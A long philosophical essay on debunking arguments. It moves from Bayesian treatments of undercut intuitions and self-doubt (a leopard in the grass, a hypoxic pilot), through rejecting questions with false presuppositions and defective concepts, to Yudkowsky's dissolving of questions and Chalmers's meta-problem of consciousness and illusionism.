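When the prior is extremely low, an undercut intuition can leave someone with no reason to raise the question. Suppose the probability that the animal in the grass is an escaped leopard is one in a million, and the walker then gets a feeling that it is one. Even if the feeling were 18 times as likely with a leopard there as without one, the probability would rise only to about 18 in a million. If he then learns that he gets the feeling just as often without a leopard, the probability goes back to one in a million.

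It still makes sense to ask whether there is a leopard in the grass, and he could find the true answer by looking. But without the feeling he has no more reason to ask about a leopard than about an escaped wolf or python. If he keeps wondering about the leopard, he makes a mistake that some writers on reasoning call privileging the hypothesis, which means singling out one possibility without evidence that favours it over the others. The colleagues who wondered whether the man had a twin were in the same position once they knew that the date on the photograph was wrong.

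Reviving such a possibility takes a great deal of evidence. If the walker had a test for leopards as good as his camera, with a likelihood ratio of 8, he would need seven independent positive results before a leopard was more likely than not. Getting those results would take a lot of time, and he would have had no reason to start testing.

A leopard may be dangerous enough to justify a look even at these odds, if looking takes almost no effort. But the man could give the same reason for investigating every other equally unlikely danger, and he can't investigate them all. The ordinary animal, at 20%, remains a serious possibility, and he has good reason to wonder about it even if he never trusts his feelings again.

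### Doubting one's own reasoning

So far the suspect evidence has been a feeling or a perception, which a person can treat like an instrument reading. Many philosophical beliefs also depend on reasoning, and Schoenfield argues that Bayesian accounts have difficulty when a debunker casts doubt on how someone evaluated her evidence.

Her main example is a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia, whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles instead. At first she is 50% confident that she does. She reads the dials, reasons about them correctly, and becomes confident that the fuel will last. Ground control then warns her that she has probably been suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement without the pilot noticing. Pilots in this state do no better than chance at evaluating such readings. She is in fact well, but she has every reason to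 believe the warning. Many philosophers think she should go back to 50%, although others, including White, have argued against this.

The standard Bayesian account describes an ideal reasoner who has worked out in advance what every possible piece of evidence would support. Before boarding, such a pilot would already be confident that there was enough fuel if the dials gave those readings. Her brain's later condition doesn't affect the fuel in the tank or what the dials indicate about it. So, given her prior, she should ignore the warning and remain confident. Faulty colour vision doesn't cause this problem, because the wall's looking red is evidence that it is red only if her eyes work.

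Treating her reasoning as another instrument doesn't solve the problem. The instrument's reading would be her judgement that the dials support the claim that she has enough fuel. For the warning to bring her back to 50%, she must have started out 50% confident that the dials support this claim and 50% confident that they support the opposite. But then the dials should leave her at 50% about the fuel before she reads her own judgement, which means that on their own they support neither claim. If she understands this, she can't sincerely judge that they support the claim that she has enough fuel, so the instrument gives no reading. Schoenfield concludes that the same standard of rationality can't be both what the instrument measures and the rule for using it.

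Schoenfield sketches a way out, which she says is far from a finished account. It distinguishes what a person would answer immediately from what she would answer after thinking carefully. The pilot's immediate opinion about the dials is neutral, and she normally defers to her considered opinion as she would to an expert's. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops deferring and returns to neutral. She is now uncertain about how reliable her own thinking is, so the contradiction does not arise. But Schoenfield has to give up the idea that the pilot is uncertain about what it is rational to believe, and her sketch no longer describes an ideal reasoner.

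The problem affects many debunking arguments that philosophers make against one another. Cohen may have accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction because of arguments he heard at Oxford, and someone could tell him that Oxford also taught him to find those arguments convincing. To return to his prior, he would need to know how confident he should have been before he evaluated any of them. He may never have had such a figure, unlike the walker, who could ask a ranger for his 20%.

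## When a question should be rejected instead of answered

The calculations about rustles and leopards depended on the question having a true answer. For some questions every available answer is wrong, so evidence that favours one answer over another doesn't help. A debunking argument that showed a question to be like this would give people a reason to reject the question, as well as weakening their reasons for believing an answer.

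### Presuppositions and corrective answers

If someone asks a man, "When did you stop cheating on your taxes?", any date he gives will imply that he used to cheat. This is a presupposition of the question, something that must be true for the question to have any true answer, so if he has never cheated, no date is correct.

If someone is asked "When did you stop cheating?", a date would be a direct answer, which accepts the presupposition that they cheated, while "I have never cheated" would be a corrective answer, which rejects it. Moldovan (2022), in *Questions, Presuppositions and Fallacies*, illustrates the difference with an apocryphal story in which King Charles II asks the members of the Royal Society why a dead fish makes a full bowl of water overflow and a live fish does not. They try to explain it. Any explanation they found would be a direct answer, and it would be wrong, because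 a live fish makes the bowl overflow too, as they could have discovered by testing it.

Whether someone asked a question fairly is a separate issue from whether it has a true answer. Suppose the guest did cheat until 2019, but nobody has shown it. The question's presupposition is true and the question has a true answer, but he can still object that it treats a disputed accusation as settled. Conversely, Moldovan points out that two people who both wrongly believe that France has a king can discuss how old he is without either of them playing a trick, although no age is correct.

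People who reject a question can often answer a similar one. Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025), in *Is this a bullshit question?*, describe a scene from the film *My Cousin Vinny* in which a prosecutor tests an expert witness by asking for the correct ignition timing of a 1955 Chevrolet with a certain engine and carburettor. She replies that Chevrolet didn't make that engine until 1962 and didn't offer it in that model with that carburettor until 1964, and then gives the timing for the 1964 car.

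It isn't always clear whether an answer is direct or corrective. If the children in the haunted house ask who is walking about upstairs, "nobody" seems to deny a presupposition of their question. But Cordes (2021), in *Asking and Answering*, describes a proposal by Floris Roelofsen that questions with words like "who" and "where" presuppose nothing that rules out a negative answer. "Nobody" would then be an ordinary true answer, though the children learn the same thing either way.

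### Rejecting as an attitude of its own

Philosophers traditionally recognise three attitudes that a person can take to a claim, which are belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement. In *Rejecting the Question*, Rosa (2025) argues that this list leaves one out. One of his examples is the question of when David Hume wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Someone who knows that Immanuel Kant wrote it doesn't believe any answer of the form "Hume wrote it in such a year", and she isn't undecided between the years either. She rejects the question, which Rosa defines as treating it as though it had no true direct answer.

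Rejecting a question means treating it as having no true answer, which is different from having no attitude to it. Someone who has never heard of Hume has no belief about when Hume wrote the *Critique*, but they haven't rejected the question, as someone who knows that Kant wrote it would.

Rejecting a question is also different from noticing that a sentence doesn't yet express a definite question. Rosa's example is the question of what life is. If the word "life" has several meanings and the speaker hasn't settled on one, there is no particular question to reject. Similarly, people who ask about the falling tree haven't asked anything definite until they say which sense of "sound" they mean.

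### Can people reject a yes-or-no question?

Someone could clearly reject every date for Hume's *Critique*. Yes-or-no questions are harder to reject, because denying that the answer is yes seems to mean saying that it is no. Rosa thinks that people can reject these questions too. He rejects "Does Alice from *Alice in Wonderland* like porridge?" because Lewis Carroll never says, and Rosa thinks there is no further fact about it. He contrasts this with "Does Arnold Schwarzenegger like porridge?", which has a true answer that Rosa doesn't know. Someone could also reject "Is Jack bald?" because Jack is a borderline case, or "Will there be a third world war?" because the future is not yet settled.

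In these cases the person may not think the question has a false presupposition. "Is Jack bald?" presupposes that Jack is either bald or not bald. Rosa treats that claim as neither true nor false, and some philosophers of vagueness think it is true even though neither "Jack is bald" nor "Jack is not bald" is true. Rosa therefore defines rejection by the lack of a true direct answer instead of by a false presupposition.

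The obvious objection appeals to bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false. If bivalence holds, one of the two answers about Jack must be true. Rosa replies that his account doesn't require anyone to give up bivalence. A person can recognise that other people reject a question and still think they are wrong to reject it, just as she can recognise that some people believe the earth is flat.

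This reply succeeds, but it shows only that people can take this attitude to yes-or-no questions. Whether they are ever right to take it is still in dispute, and Rosa himself says that it would be incoherent for someone who accepts bivalence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, for instance, thinks that it is either true or false that Jack is bald, although nobody can know which, so he should suspend judgement. The example of Alice can also be disputed, since one could say that the only real issue is whether the book describes her as liking porridge, which it doesn't.

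Rosa could have chosen a question with an ordinary false presupposition, such as one Moldovan discusses: "Do you regret having been unfair to your political opponents?" A politician who has always been fair can't comfortably say yes or no, because both answers suggest that he was unfair. But a defender of bivalence can say that "no" is true but misleading, since nobody regrets something he knows he never did.

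A debunker who wants to reject a yes-or-no question therefore has to argue against both answers. If she thinks ghosts do not exist, she should answer "no" when asked whether a house is haunted, and has no reason to reject the question. But she could reject the question of how long the ghost has lived there, because it presupposes a ghost.

### Suspended judgement leaves the question open

Many debunking arguments conclude that people should suspend judgement. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, argues that to suspend judgement is to take an attitude towards a question that one still treats as open, which is very different from giving up on it. A person who suspends judgement has put the question on a mental list of things to find out, even if she isn't currently trying to answer it.

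Part of Friedman's case comes from grammar. In English, we can say that someone "suspends judgement about whether it will rain", but not that they "suspend judgement that it will rain". Friedman (2024) adds, in *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude*, that someone can suspend judgement about what the earth's core is made of without having heard of sulphur. That person can't have any attitude to the claim that the core is made of sulphur, although it is one of the possible answers. So suspending judgement must be an attitude towards the question itself and not towards each of its answers.

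Friedman also compares suspending judgement with being curious. It makes no sense to be curious or to suspend judgement about who won an election if you know who won. The same is true if you know that a question has a false presupposition. Her example is the colour of Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari. Someone who realises that Jefferson, who died in 1826, had no Ferrari should stop wondering what colour it was, and shouldn't suspend judgement about it either.

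Having no hope of answering a question isn't a reason to reject it. Friedman describes a detective who has followed every lead about how a thief escaped from a building and can think of nothing else to try. The detective can reasonably stay curious and keep suspending judgement. Similarly, nobody will ever find out how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512, but it isn't a mistake to wonder. Some debunking arguments conclude that people have no way of learning the truth about a subject. Even if that is correct, it gives them no reason to deny that there is a truth to learn.

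McGrath, Friedman's critic in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, denies that suspending judgement always involves an interest in the answer. In one of his cases, a man has to decide whether someone should lose their job, and he expects better evidence next week. He is afraid of making up his mind too soon, so he makes himself lose all curiosity in the meantime. McGrath thinks the man is still suspending judgement. Friedman replies that if he has no interest left, he has gone back to what she calls the null state, in which a person believes no answer but has no attitude to the question. She admits that intuition alone can't settle which description is right. The dispute makes little difference here, because on both accounts the man thinks there is an answer and expects next week's evidence to bear on it.

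The null state describes the walker who stopped wondering about an escaped leopard. He has dropped the question without rejecting it or keeping it in mind as something to find out. A report of an escape from the local zoo would give him a reason to take it up again.

A debunker who concludes that people should suspend judgement has therefore left their question open. She can't consistently add that the question has no true answer, because then people should reject it. Rosa explains the difference in terms of possibilities. He doesn't know whether the Australian town of Bendigo has a shop that sells açaí, so for him it may or may not have one. When he rejects the question of whether Jack is bald, he rules out both that Jack is bald and that Jack isn't. The two can be confused because "suspend judgement" also has a looser meaning, to refrain from judging either way, and Rosa notes that people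 who reject a question do that too.

### Four ways for a concept to be defective

A debunker can criticise a concept used to state a belief instead of the belief itself. She might say that if the concept is defective, questions that use it are defective too. Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, complains that philosophers have concentrated on explaining where beliefs come from and treated concepts as a special case. A concept by itself is neither true nor false, so it can't be mistaken in the way a belief can, but Queloz describes several other things that can be wrong with one. These have different effects on questions.

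A concept may refer to nothing. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist, so no one can correctly say what it weighs or what colour it is. But the answer to "Does charcoal contain phlogiston?" is no, and "Why did chemists believe in phlogiston?" is a good question for historians. Queloz, following Richard Joyce, makes a similar distinction about beliefs. Learning that phlogiston doesn't exist casts doubt only on beliefs that imply it does, so it doesn't undermine a chemist's belief that he used to believe in phlogiston.

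Empty concepts are not always bad. Queloz mentions scientific idealisations and literary characters, which people use knowing that nothing matches them. No surface is completely free of friction, but a physics student can correctly work out how fast a block would slide down a frictionless slope.

Another defect is a false presupposition. Some words apply to real things but imply something false about them. Queloz borrows the example of "slutty" from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Some behaviour fits the word, but anyone who uses it seems to accept that the behaviour deserves contempt. Asking whether a woman is slutty is like asking the honest guest when he stopped cheating, and someone who doesn't think the behaviour deserves contempt has reason to reject the question. Philosophers disagree about whether a false presupposition of this kind prevents the answers from being true or false, so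 some would say that the question has a true answer, even though nobody should give it.

The history of such a word can help people notice the presupposition, for instance by showing who introduced the word and whose interests it served. But the history can't show that the presupposition is false; for that, someone has to argue that the behaviour doesn't deserve contempt.

A concept may also fail to match the way the world divides up. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. Suppose the time is the end of 2030. An emerald that a jeweller examined this morning is green, so it is grue. The question "Is this emerald grue?" therefore has an easy, true answer. The concept causes trouble when people use it to make predictions. Someone who expects emeralds first dug up in 2031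 to be grue expects them to be blue.

Queloz suggests that the origin of a concept could reveal a mismatch like this. Children who grow up partly in virtual reality might learn concepts there that suit virtual objects but are a poor guide to physical ones. But knowing that a concept came from a virtual world isn't enough to show a mismatch. If the designers had copied physical objects accurately, the children's concepts would suit those objects too, so someone would have to compare the two worlds. Queloz also doubts that every concept is supposed to match divisions that exist independently of people. Many ethical and legal concepts serve mainly to guide and coordinate behaviour.

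Finally, a concept can be objectionable because of what it does. Queloz describes how some social scientists explain the concept of honour. It may have developed among people whose wealth, such as cattle, was easy to steal, and who had no strong central authority to protect it. A man who would fight over a small theft in the name of his honour discouraged thieves, even if a fight was worse for him than losing the animal. People who can rely on the police need the concept less for this purpose, though they may need it for others.

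In another of Queloz's examples, a young woman has let the concept of chastity guide her life. She comes to believe that the concept now mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour, and she gradually stops thinking in those terms. She doesn't conclude that claims about who is chaste are false or unjustified. Queloz says that people who still make such claims may even have knowledge, though she no longer wants that knowledge.

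So the question of whether someone is chaste still has a true answer. The young woman has dropped the question for an ethical reason, which is different from rejecting it in Rosa's sense. Her account of the concept's history supports this decision, but only together with the claims that the concept still serves the same purpose and that this purpose is bad. Queloz adds that people with different concerns might have good reason to keep a concept that she should give up.

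### Can an origin story show that a concept is empty?

Of these defects, emptiness gives a debunker the best chance of dismissing a whole set of questions at once. As Queloz describes the argument, people came to use a concept for reasons unrelated to whether the thing it refers to exists, so the thing probably doesn't exist, and any belief that implies its existence is in doubt. He notes that this may not prove the beliefs false. Joyce uses a similar argument about an imaginary pill that gives people the concept of Napoleon, who did exist.

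Knowing where a concept came from can give someone good reason to suspect that it is empty. Imagine a child makes up a name for a purple metal that hums in moonlight. We can conclude without searching that the metal almost certainly doesn't exist. But this conclusion depends on the prior as well as on the origin, as it did with Sober's slip from the urn. Very few descriptions as specific as the child's fit anything real, and there is no other evidence for this one. If she had made up a bird with a red head and black wings, a real species might well have matched it.

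Two proposed planets show why calling a question empty needs its own argument. Uranus was not moving quite as astronomers had calculated, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune near the place he had predicted. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what the theory predicted, and in 1859 Le Verrier suggested that another unknown planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was responsible. People named the planet Vulcan and spent decades looking for it, but it did not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with his new theory of gravity.

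Le Verrier arrived at the concepts of Neptune and Vulcan by much the same reasoning, so nobody could have learned from an account of that reasoning which planet was real. A complete history would have settled the question, because it would have included the fact that Neptune was pulling on Uranus and no Vulcan was pulling on Mercury. But nobody could have written that history until astronomers found out what was disturbing the two orbits. Even though Mercury's orbit needed no extra planet, one too small to affect Mercury noticeably could still have been there, and astronomers had to look for it.

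Chemists likewise rejected phlogiston because of what they learned about burning. For example, metals gain weight when they burn in air, which is hard to explain if they are losing phlogiston but easy if they are combining with oxygen. A historian who explained only why the idea of phlogiston had appealed to people would have given no good reason to think that phlogiston doesn't exist.

### False presuppositions and pseudo-problems

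Some philosophers have defined a pseudo-problem, something that only seems to be a problem, as a question with a false presupposition. In *Pseudo-Problems*, Roy Sorensen (1993) considers this a mistake. He treats dissolving a problem as an alternative to solving it. He thinks challenging an assumption that everyone shares is a useful way to dissolve a problem, but he denies that pseudo-problems can be defined this way.

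The examples above support him. The question about Hume and the *Critique* has a false presupposition, but it wouldn't puzzle anyone who knew who wrote the book. The question about the fish also has one, but the Royal Society still had a good problem to work on, which was what happens when someone puts a live fish in a full bowl. By contrast, people can argue for hours about the falling tree because "sound" has two meanings, even if neither side assumes anything false about the tree, the air or the listeners.

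A person can also find the false presupposition and still be puzzled. One of the questions in Sorensen's book is why mirrors reverse left and right but not up and down. On a common account, mirrors reverse front and back, not left and right. If a woman faces a mirror with a ring on the hand nearer the window, the ring in the mirror is also on the side nearer the window, but her reflection faces the opposite way. Someone who accepts this can reject the question and still wonder why left and right seemed to change places when up and down did not.

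## Explaining how the mind produces a question: free will and consciousness

Someone who accepts that mirrors reverse front and back can still ask why they seem to reverse left and right. Yudkowsky recommends this change, from asking why something is so to asking why it seems so, whenever a person can't imagine what an answer would look like. In *Righting a Wrong Question* he replaces "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" The first question may have no true answer, because free will may not exist, but the second must have one, because the person does hold the belief and something caused it. The second is a replacement question, one people ask instead of an unclear question because its terms are defined and they know how to settle it.

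### Following a belief back to its causes

Yudkowsky's example of the socks shows how this is supposed to work. He traces his belief that he is wearing socks back to the socks themselves, then asks why they are on his feet. He put them on because he thought his feet would get cold otherwise, which also answers the original question, "Why am I wearing socks?"

A traveller who sees a mirage can trace her belief in a lake to light from the sky, bent by hot air near the ground. If the desert is dry, "Why is there a lake here?" has no true answer, but "Why do I see a lake?" still does. She would commit the genetic fallacy if she concluded from this that there was no lake behind the next dune.

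Yudkowsky argues that a defender of free will who says "I believe in free will because I have it" still has to say what in the brain detects free will and how the detector works. He compares this with seeing socks, where he can explain each step by optics, chemistry or biology. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that Yudkowsky skips a step himself, because he doesn't say how a brain recognises socks from any angle, in any colour, even when they are blurred or full of holes.

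This is a fair criticism, but the missing step matters little for the socks. To find out whether the socks cause his belief, Yudkowsky could take them off and see whether the belief goes away. The step matters more for free will, where he wants to know what happens in the mind to make the question seem so hard.

### Explaining why and explaining how

In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky asks readers to write a "stack trace" of the free will debate. Programmers use this term for a list of the steps a program was in the middle of carrying out. An evolutionary explanation, such as that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so had more children, would not be enough. Yudkowsky calls this explanation bogus, and even if it were correct, it would leave out what happens in a person's mind when they feel that they could have chosen differently.

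His network for the falling tree is meant to explain how the mind produces the question. Its outer units might represent whether the air vibrates, whether a recorder would pick anything up, and whether anybody hears anything, while its central unit might represent "sound". With five outer units, the central unit reduces the number of connections needed from ten, one for each pair, to five, one for each outer unit.

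When someone drops a plate in a busy kitchen, the air vibrates and people hear it, so the outer units for vibrating air and hearing are both on, and the central unit switches on too. When a tree falls in an empty forest, the unit for vibrating air is on but the unit for hearing is off, so the central unit receives conflicting signals. Whether the central unit should be on can then seem like an open question, even to someone who knows everything else about the tree, although the unit doesn't stand for any further fact.

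This account also predicts when the question will bother people. Nobody argues about whether the plate made a sound, because the outer units agree. The evidence for the network is still slight, since the simpler claim that "sound" has two meanings makes the same prediction.

Yudkowsky leaves free will as an exercise, but an answer could begin with how people make decisions. A woman choosing between soup and salad imagines eating each one. While she compares them, she has to treat both as things she could order, because there is no point in considering a dish she has already ruled out. She also can't tell what she will choose until she finishes comparing. Both options will therefore feel open to her, even if the state of her brain an hour earlier had already determined that she would order the soup.

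If this is right, it explains a large part of the intuition. But people also ask about free will when they want to know whom to blame. Another reader of *Righting a Wrong Question* imagines the trial of a thief. The prosecutor says he stole of his own free will, and the defence says he is a kleptomaniac who can't help it. The reader thinks the real issue is whether prison would discourage the thief, which a court could investigate. Someone who believes thieves deserve punishment whether or not it discourages them would say that this changes the subject from what the thief deserves. An account of how options come to feel open doesn't answer that question either.

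Most debunking arguments don't dissolve the question by Yudkowsky's standard. Error management theory suggests why a jumpy man might have evolved to feel that an animal is in the grass, but it doesn't describe how a rustle produces that feeling, step by step. Cohen's remark about Oxford doesn't describe how his education made the analytic-synthetic distinction seem convincing. Such arguments can still undercut a belief, just as a man can stop trusting his clock without knowing which part broke. Yudkowsky accepts that someone may prove a belief false before she can explain how people come to hold it, but he thinks she should then admit that she hasn't finished and keep investigating.

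### Puzzlement as a test

Yudkowsky's test for having dissolved a question is that no puzzlement remains. He regards even vague dissatisfaction as a warning that the explanation is incomplete. He says that people who have really dissolved a question will know it, but that people who think they have may be wrong. Similarly, people know when they are awake but not when they are dreaming.

He is right that people can be satisfied with an explanation when they shouldn't be. He mentions one cause: a crushing refutation of free will feels like a victory for one's own side, so people may not notice how much they have left unexplained. A member of the Royal Society who thought of a clever reason why a live fish doesn't make a full bowl overflow would also have stopped being puzzled, even though the fish does make it overflow.

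People can also remain puzzled after they get a good answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the other closed door. People can follow this proof, confirm it by playing the game with cards, and still feel that the two closed doors must be equally likely to hide the car.

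Yudkowsky could reply that these people have an answer but don't yet understand how their minds produce the feeling. That may be true, but if he gave this reply whenever puzzlement remained, nothing could count against his test, and it wouldn't help us judge whether an explanation was good. A better test is whether the explanation correctly predicts when people will be puzzled. For instance, if people feel that the doors are equally likely because they ignore what the host knows, the feeling should weaken in a version that makes his knowledge more obvious, such as one where he opens 98 of a hundred doors.

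### The meta-problem of consciousness

Yudkowsky would replace the question "Why am I conscious?" with "Why do I think I'm conscious?" In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2018) proposes a research programme on a similar question. He is concerned with phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature.

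Chalmers distinguishes the hard problem of consciousness from the easy ones. The easy problems are to explain what people can do, such as learn, remember and describe what they see. Scientists know in principle how to solve these, by finding the brain mechanism responsible for each ability. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience. It seems that someone could explain everything a brain does when a person burns her hand and still wonder why it hurts.

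The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem of consciousness. People say that they can't see how consciousness could be physical, or that explaining behaviour doesn't explain consciousness. Saying such things is behaviour, so Chalmers counts the meta-problem as one of the easy problems, provided that physical processes can explain all human behaviour. He also requires the explanation to be topic-neutral, meaning that it may not mention consciousness or anything equivalent. Without this rule, someone could say that people find consciousness puzzling because they notice its puzzling features, and would then still have to explain consciousness.

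Chalmers reviews several possible explanations of the intuition that consciousness is non-physical. One comes from the philosopher David Armstrong, who compared the intuition to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head. The audience doesn't see a head and gets the impression that she has none. Similarly, people don't notice that their experiences are brain processes and get the impression that they aren't. Chalmers objects that Armstrong needs to explain why failing to notice something would give people the impression that it isn't so. People often see someone whose head is out of view without thinking the person headless, and people who have no idea how a computer works don't usually think its workings are non-physical.

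He finds a comparison with colour more promising. The visual system has to keep track of which objects look alike, but it has no information about the physics of their surfaces. It can solve this simply by representing objects as having basic qualities that vary on three scales, from red to green, blue to yellow, and light to dark. This works even if no object has such a quality. The brain might keep track of its own states in the same way, because it has no information about its neurons. Those states would then seem to have simple qualities that can't be reduced to anything physical. Like Yudkowsky's central unit, the qualities would be a shortcut that didn't stand for anything so simple in the world.

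Chalmers points out two difficulties with this. First, people also know directly that they believe Paris is in France, without knowing anything about the neurons involved, yet beliefs don't seem nearly as mysterious as pains. He suspects the difference lies in a sense of acquaintance, the impression that an experience is directly present to the person who has it, but that impression would then need explaining. Second, people accept fairly easily that objects lack the colours they seem to have, but find it very hard to accept that their pains are illusory. Kammerer (2018), in *Can you believe it?*, argues that anyone who calls consciousness an illusion must explain this resistance too, and that current theories can't.

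It is also unclear how many people have these intuitions. Chalmers assumes they are widespread and says he would welcome research to test this. *No Problem* (2019) reports a cross-cultural study and argues that many people may not think there is a problem of consciousness. The study extends earlier work by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, who found that people were much readier to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. They concluded that ordinary people don't put seeing red and feeling pain under a single concept of experience. Chalmers replies that "see" can also mean merely detecting a colour, which a robot can obviously do. If the intuitions are common mainly among philosophers, their explanation might have more to do with philosophical training than with how every brain represents itself.

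### A debunking argument about consciousness

Illusionism is the view that consciousness is, or involves, an illusion that people have about their own minds. Weak illusionists think that consciousness exists but lacks some features it seems to have, such as being non-physical. Strong illusionists think that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist. Chalmers is not an illusionist, but he takes the view seriously and thinks that debunking arguments are the best support for it. He sets out one as follows:

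1. Some correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The conclusion doesn't say that consciousness is an illusion, although Chalmers thinks illusionism would be a natural next step for anyone who accepted it.

Chalmers's most important reply concerns the word "independent". A neuroscientist could explain a woman's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing her brain, without mentioning the table. Her belief is still well founded if the table caused those brain states. So the second premise is plausible only if consciousness neither causes the beliefs nor makes up any part of their cause. Solving the meta-problem wouldn't establish this, because it would show only that someone can explain the intuitions without mentioning consciousness.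 A programmer might likewise explain how people do mental arithmetic without mentioning neurons, even though neurons carry out the arithmetic. Chalmers is attracted to the view that consciousness plays a similar role in producing the intuitions, which he calls realizationism.

Chalmers has two other replies. The first is that a belief about a present pain partly consists of that pain, so an explanation that left out the pain would not fully explain the belief. The second is that acquaintance with our experiences justifies our beliefs about them, whatever caused those beliefs. The second reply conflicts with a principle Yudkowsky applied to the socks, that nobody can gain information about something without interacting with it. Chalmers quotes an essay in which Yudkowsky argues that if consciousness has no effect on the physical world, then physical causes alone made Chalmers write his papers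 about it, and it would take a separate miracle for the papers to be true.

Chalmers admits that this worry makes him uncomfortable, and he turns it into a second argument. If our intuitions about consciousness can be explained independently of consciousness, then they could be correct only by coincidence. The argument denies that they are correct by coincidence and concludes that they are false. The first argument doesn't go that far, because the origin of the intuitions doesn't by itself rule out a coincidence. If consciousness helps to cause the intuitions, their correctness may not depend on luck, but Chalmers concedes that it would still seem lucky that consciousness plays this role when something else might have.

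In *Disillusioned*, Balog rejects the first premise of the original argument. She imagines someone who likes all carnations except bright red ones, and who says of a red one, "I don't want this carnation in my house." The sentence doesn't mention colour, but an explanation that left out the flower's redness couldn't show why the person says this about red carnations and not pink ones. Balog thinks a topic-neutral explanation has the same fault. It has to show why people are puzzled by their pains and not their beliefs. She argues that this requires bringing in acquaintance, which she thinks nobody can describe in topic-neutral terms.

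Balog grants that a scientist could in principle explain the intuitions as events in the brain, but she thinks this would be a different project, because it would explain nerve activity and not why people find certain thoughts natural. A debunker might be content with that explanation, since it would cover the causes of everything people say and write about consciousness. But Balog is a physicalist, meaning she thinks everything is physical, so she can answer that an explanation in terms of nerve cells may describe experiences without calling them that.

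### Does anything remain to be explained?

Chalmers says that solving the meta-problem need not dissolve the hard problem, and that weak illusionism can't dissolve it either. If someone learns that her pain is physical, although it doesn't seem to be, she can still ask why those physical processes hurt. Only strong illusionism would remove the question, by denying that anyone feels pain. Chalmers thinks this is coherent but plainly false, because people do sometimes feel pain.

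Keith Frankish (2019) argues in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness* that once someone has explained all our intuitions about consciousness in topic-neutral terms, nothing remains to be explained. A realist, who thinks that phenomenal consciousness exists, may reply that consciousness itself remains. Frankish asks what could justify her confidence in it after all the intuitions have been explained away. He thinks she would need an extravagant theory, probably involving a non-physical substance or a mysterious inner subjectivity, and that it would be simpler to conclude that the meta-problem is the only problem.

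The Effective Altruism Forum essay *no ghost in the machine* supports a similar view by predicting that consciousness will turn out like biological life, which scientists explained by uncovering its mechanisms. The comparison is a good one if explaining consciousness only requires explaining what brains do, just as explaining life only required explaining how organisms grow, feed and reproduce. Chalmers calls the problem hard because he thinks experience is something more than what brains do.

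Frankish's argument also depends on the phrase "explained away". A topic-neutral explanation doesn't mention consciousness, but consciousness could still be among the causes of the intuitions, as the table was in the earlier example. The intuitions would then be more like the belief about the socks than like the mirage. Frankish therefore also has to argue that a theory without consciousness is simpler. This would be a good argument if intuitions were the only reason to believe in consciousness, which would then be like the leopard the walker no longer had reason to wonder about.

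In *Not Disillusioned*, an earlier reply to his critics, Frankish (2016) makes a more modest recommendation. He agrees that people have a powerful intuition that phenomenal consciousness is real, but says that, while neuroscience is still at an early stage, the rational policy is to distrust the intuition and see how far illusionist research can get. Someone could follow this policy without deciding whether consciousness is an illusion. The psychologist Susan Blackmore is similarly cautious. She welcomes the research but doesn't think any illusionist theory has entirely got rid of the hard problem.

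### Three explanations of the same reports

In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, Ben White (2021) doubts that research on the meta-problem will help either side. He divides responses to the hard problem into three groups and argues that each can explain why people say consciousness is puzzling.

| View | What it claims | Why people say consciousness is puzzling |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reductive realism | Experience exists and is not a physical process or function | Experience accompanies the brain processes behind the reports, or helps to produce them |
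| Reductive realism | Experience exists and is a physical process or function | People represent some of their physical states as if they were non-physical |
| Eliminativism | Phenomenal consciousness does not exist | People represent themselves as having special qualities that nothing has |

All three views are compatible with people having simplified representations of their own minds. The views differ on what, if anything, these represent. Ben White argues that nobody can tell which explanation of a person's reports is correct without first taking a position on the hard problem. The explanation therefore can't be used to choose between the positions. If the reports are equally probable on all three views, the likelihood ratio between any two views is 1, so by Bayes' rule the reports don't favor either one.

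This undermines both the debunking argument and the hope that solving the meta-problem will explain consciousness. Ben White points out that the existence of a second theory that explains the same evidence is no reason to think the first is false. He adds that realists also base their view on what they find when they attend to their experiences, and on the lack of any agreed physical account of those experiences. An illusionist will say that the first reason relies on the same intuitions. The second is weak, because scientists may not have found the right account yet.

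Research could still rule out particular versions of these views. René Descartes thought that a non-physical mind moves the body by acting on the brain's pineal gland. If neuroscientists traced someone's remarks about consciousness back through the brain and found that physical causes fully accounted for each step, that would be strong evidence against Descartes. It wouldn't be evidence against the view that the physical processes are themselves experiences, or that experience underlies them. Ben White allows that a view could fail because it can't explain the reports at all, but he expects some version of each view to survive.

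### What counts as evidence of pain

Illusionists and realists could agree about every brain process and every word that people say, and still disagree about whether anyone feels pain. They disagree about whether a person with toothache has any evidence of pain beyond her own judgement that she is in pain. If she doesn't, then explaining the judgement explains all the evidence, and asking whether the tooth really hurts would be like asking whether a falling tree really made a sound when every other fact about the fall is already known. But if the pain itself is also evidence, explaining the judgement leaves the pain unexplained.

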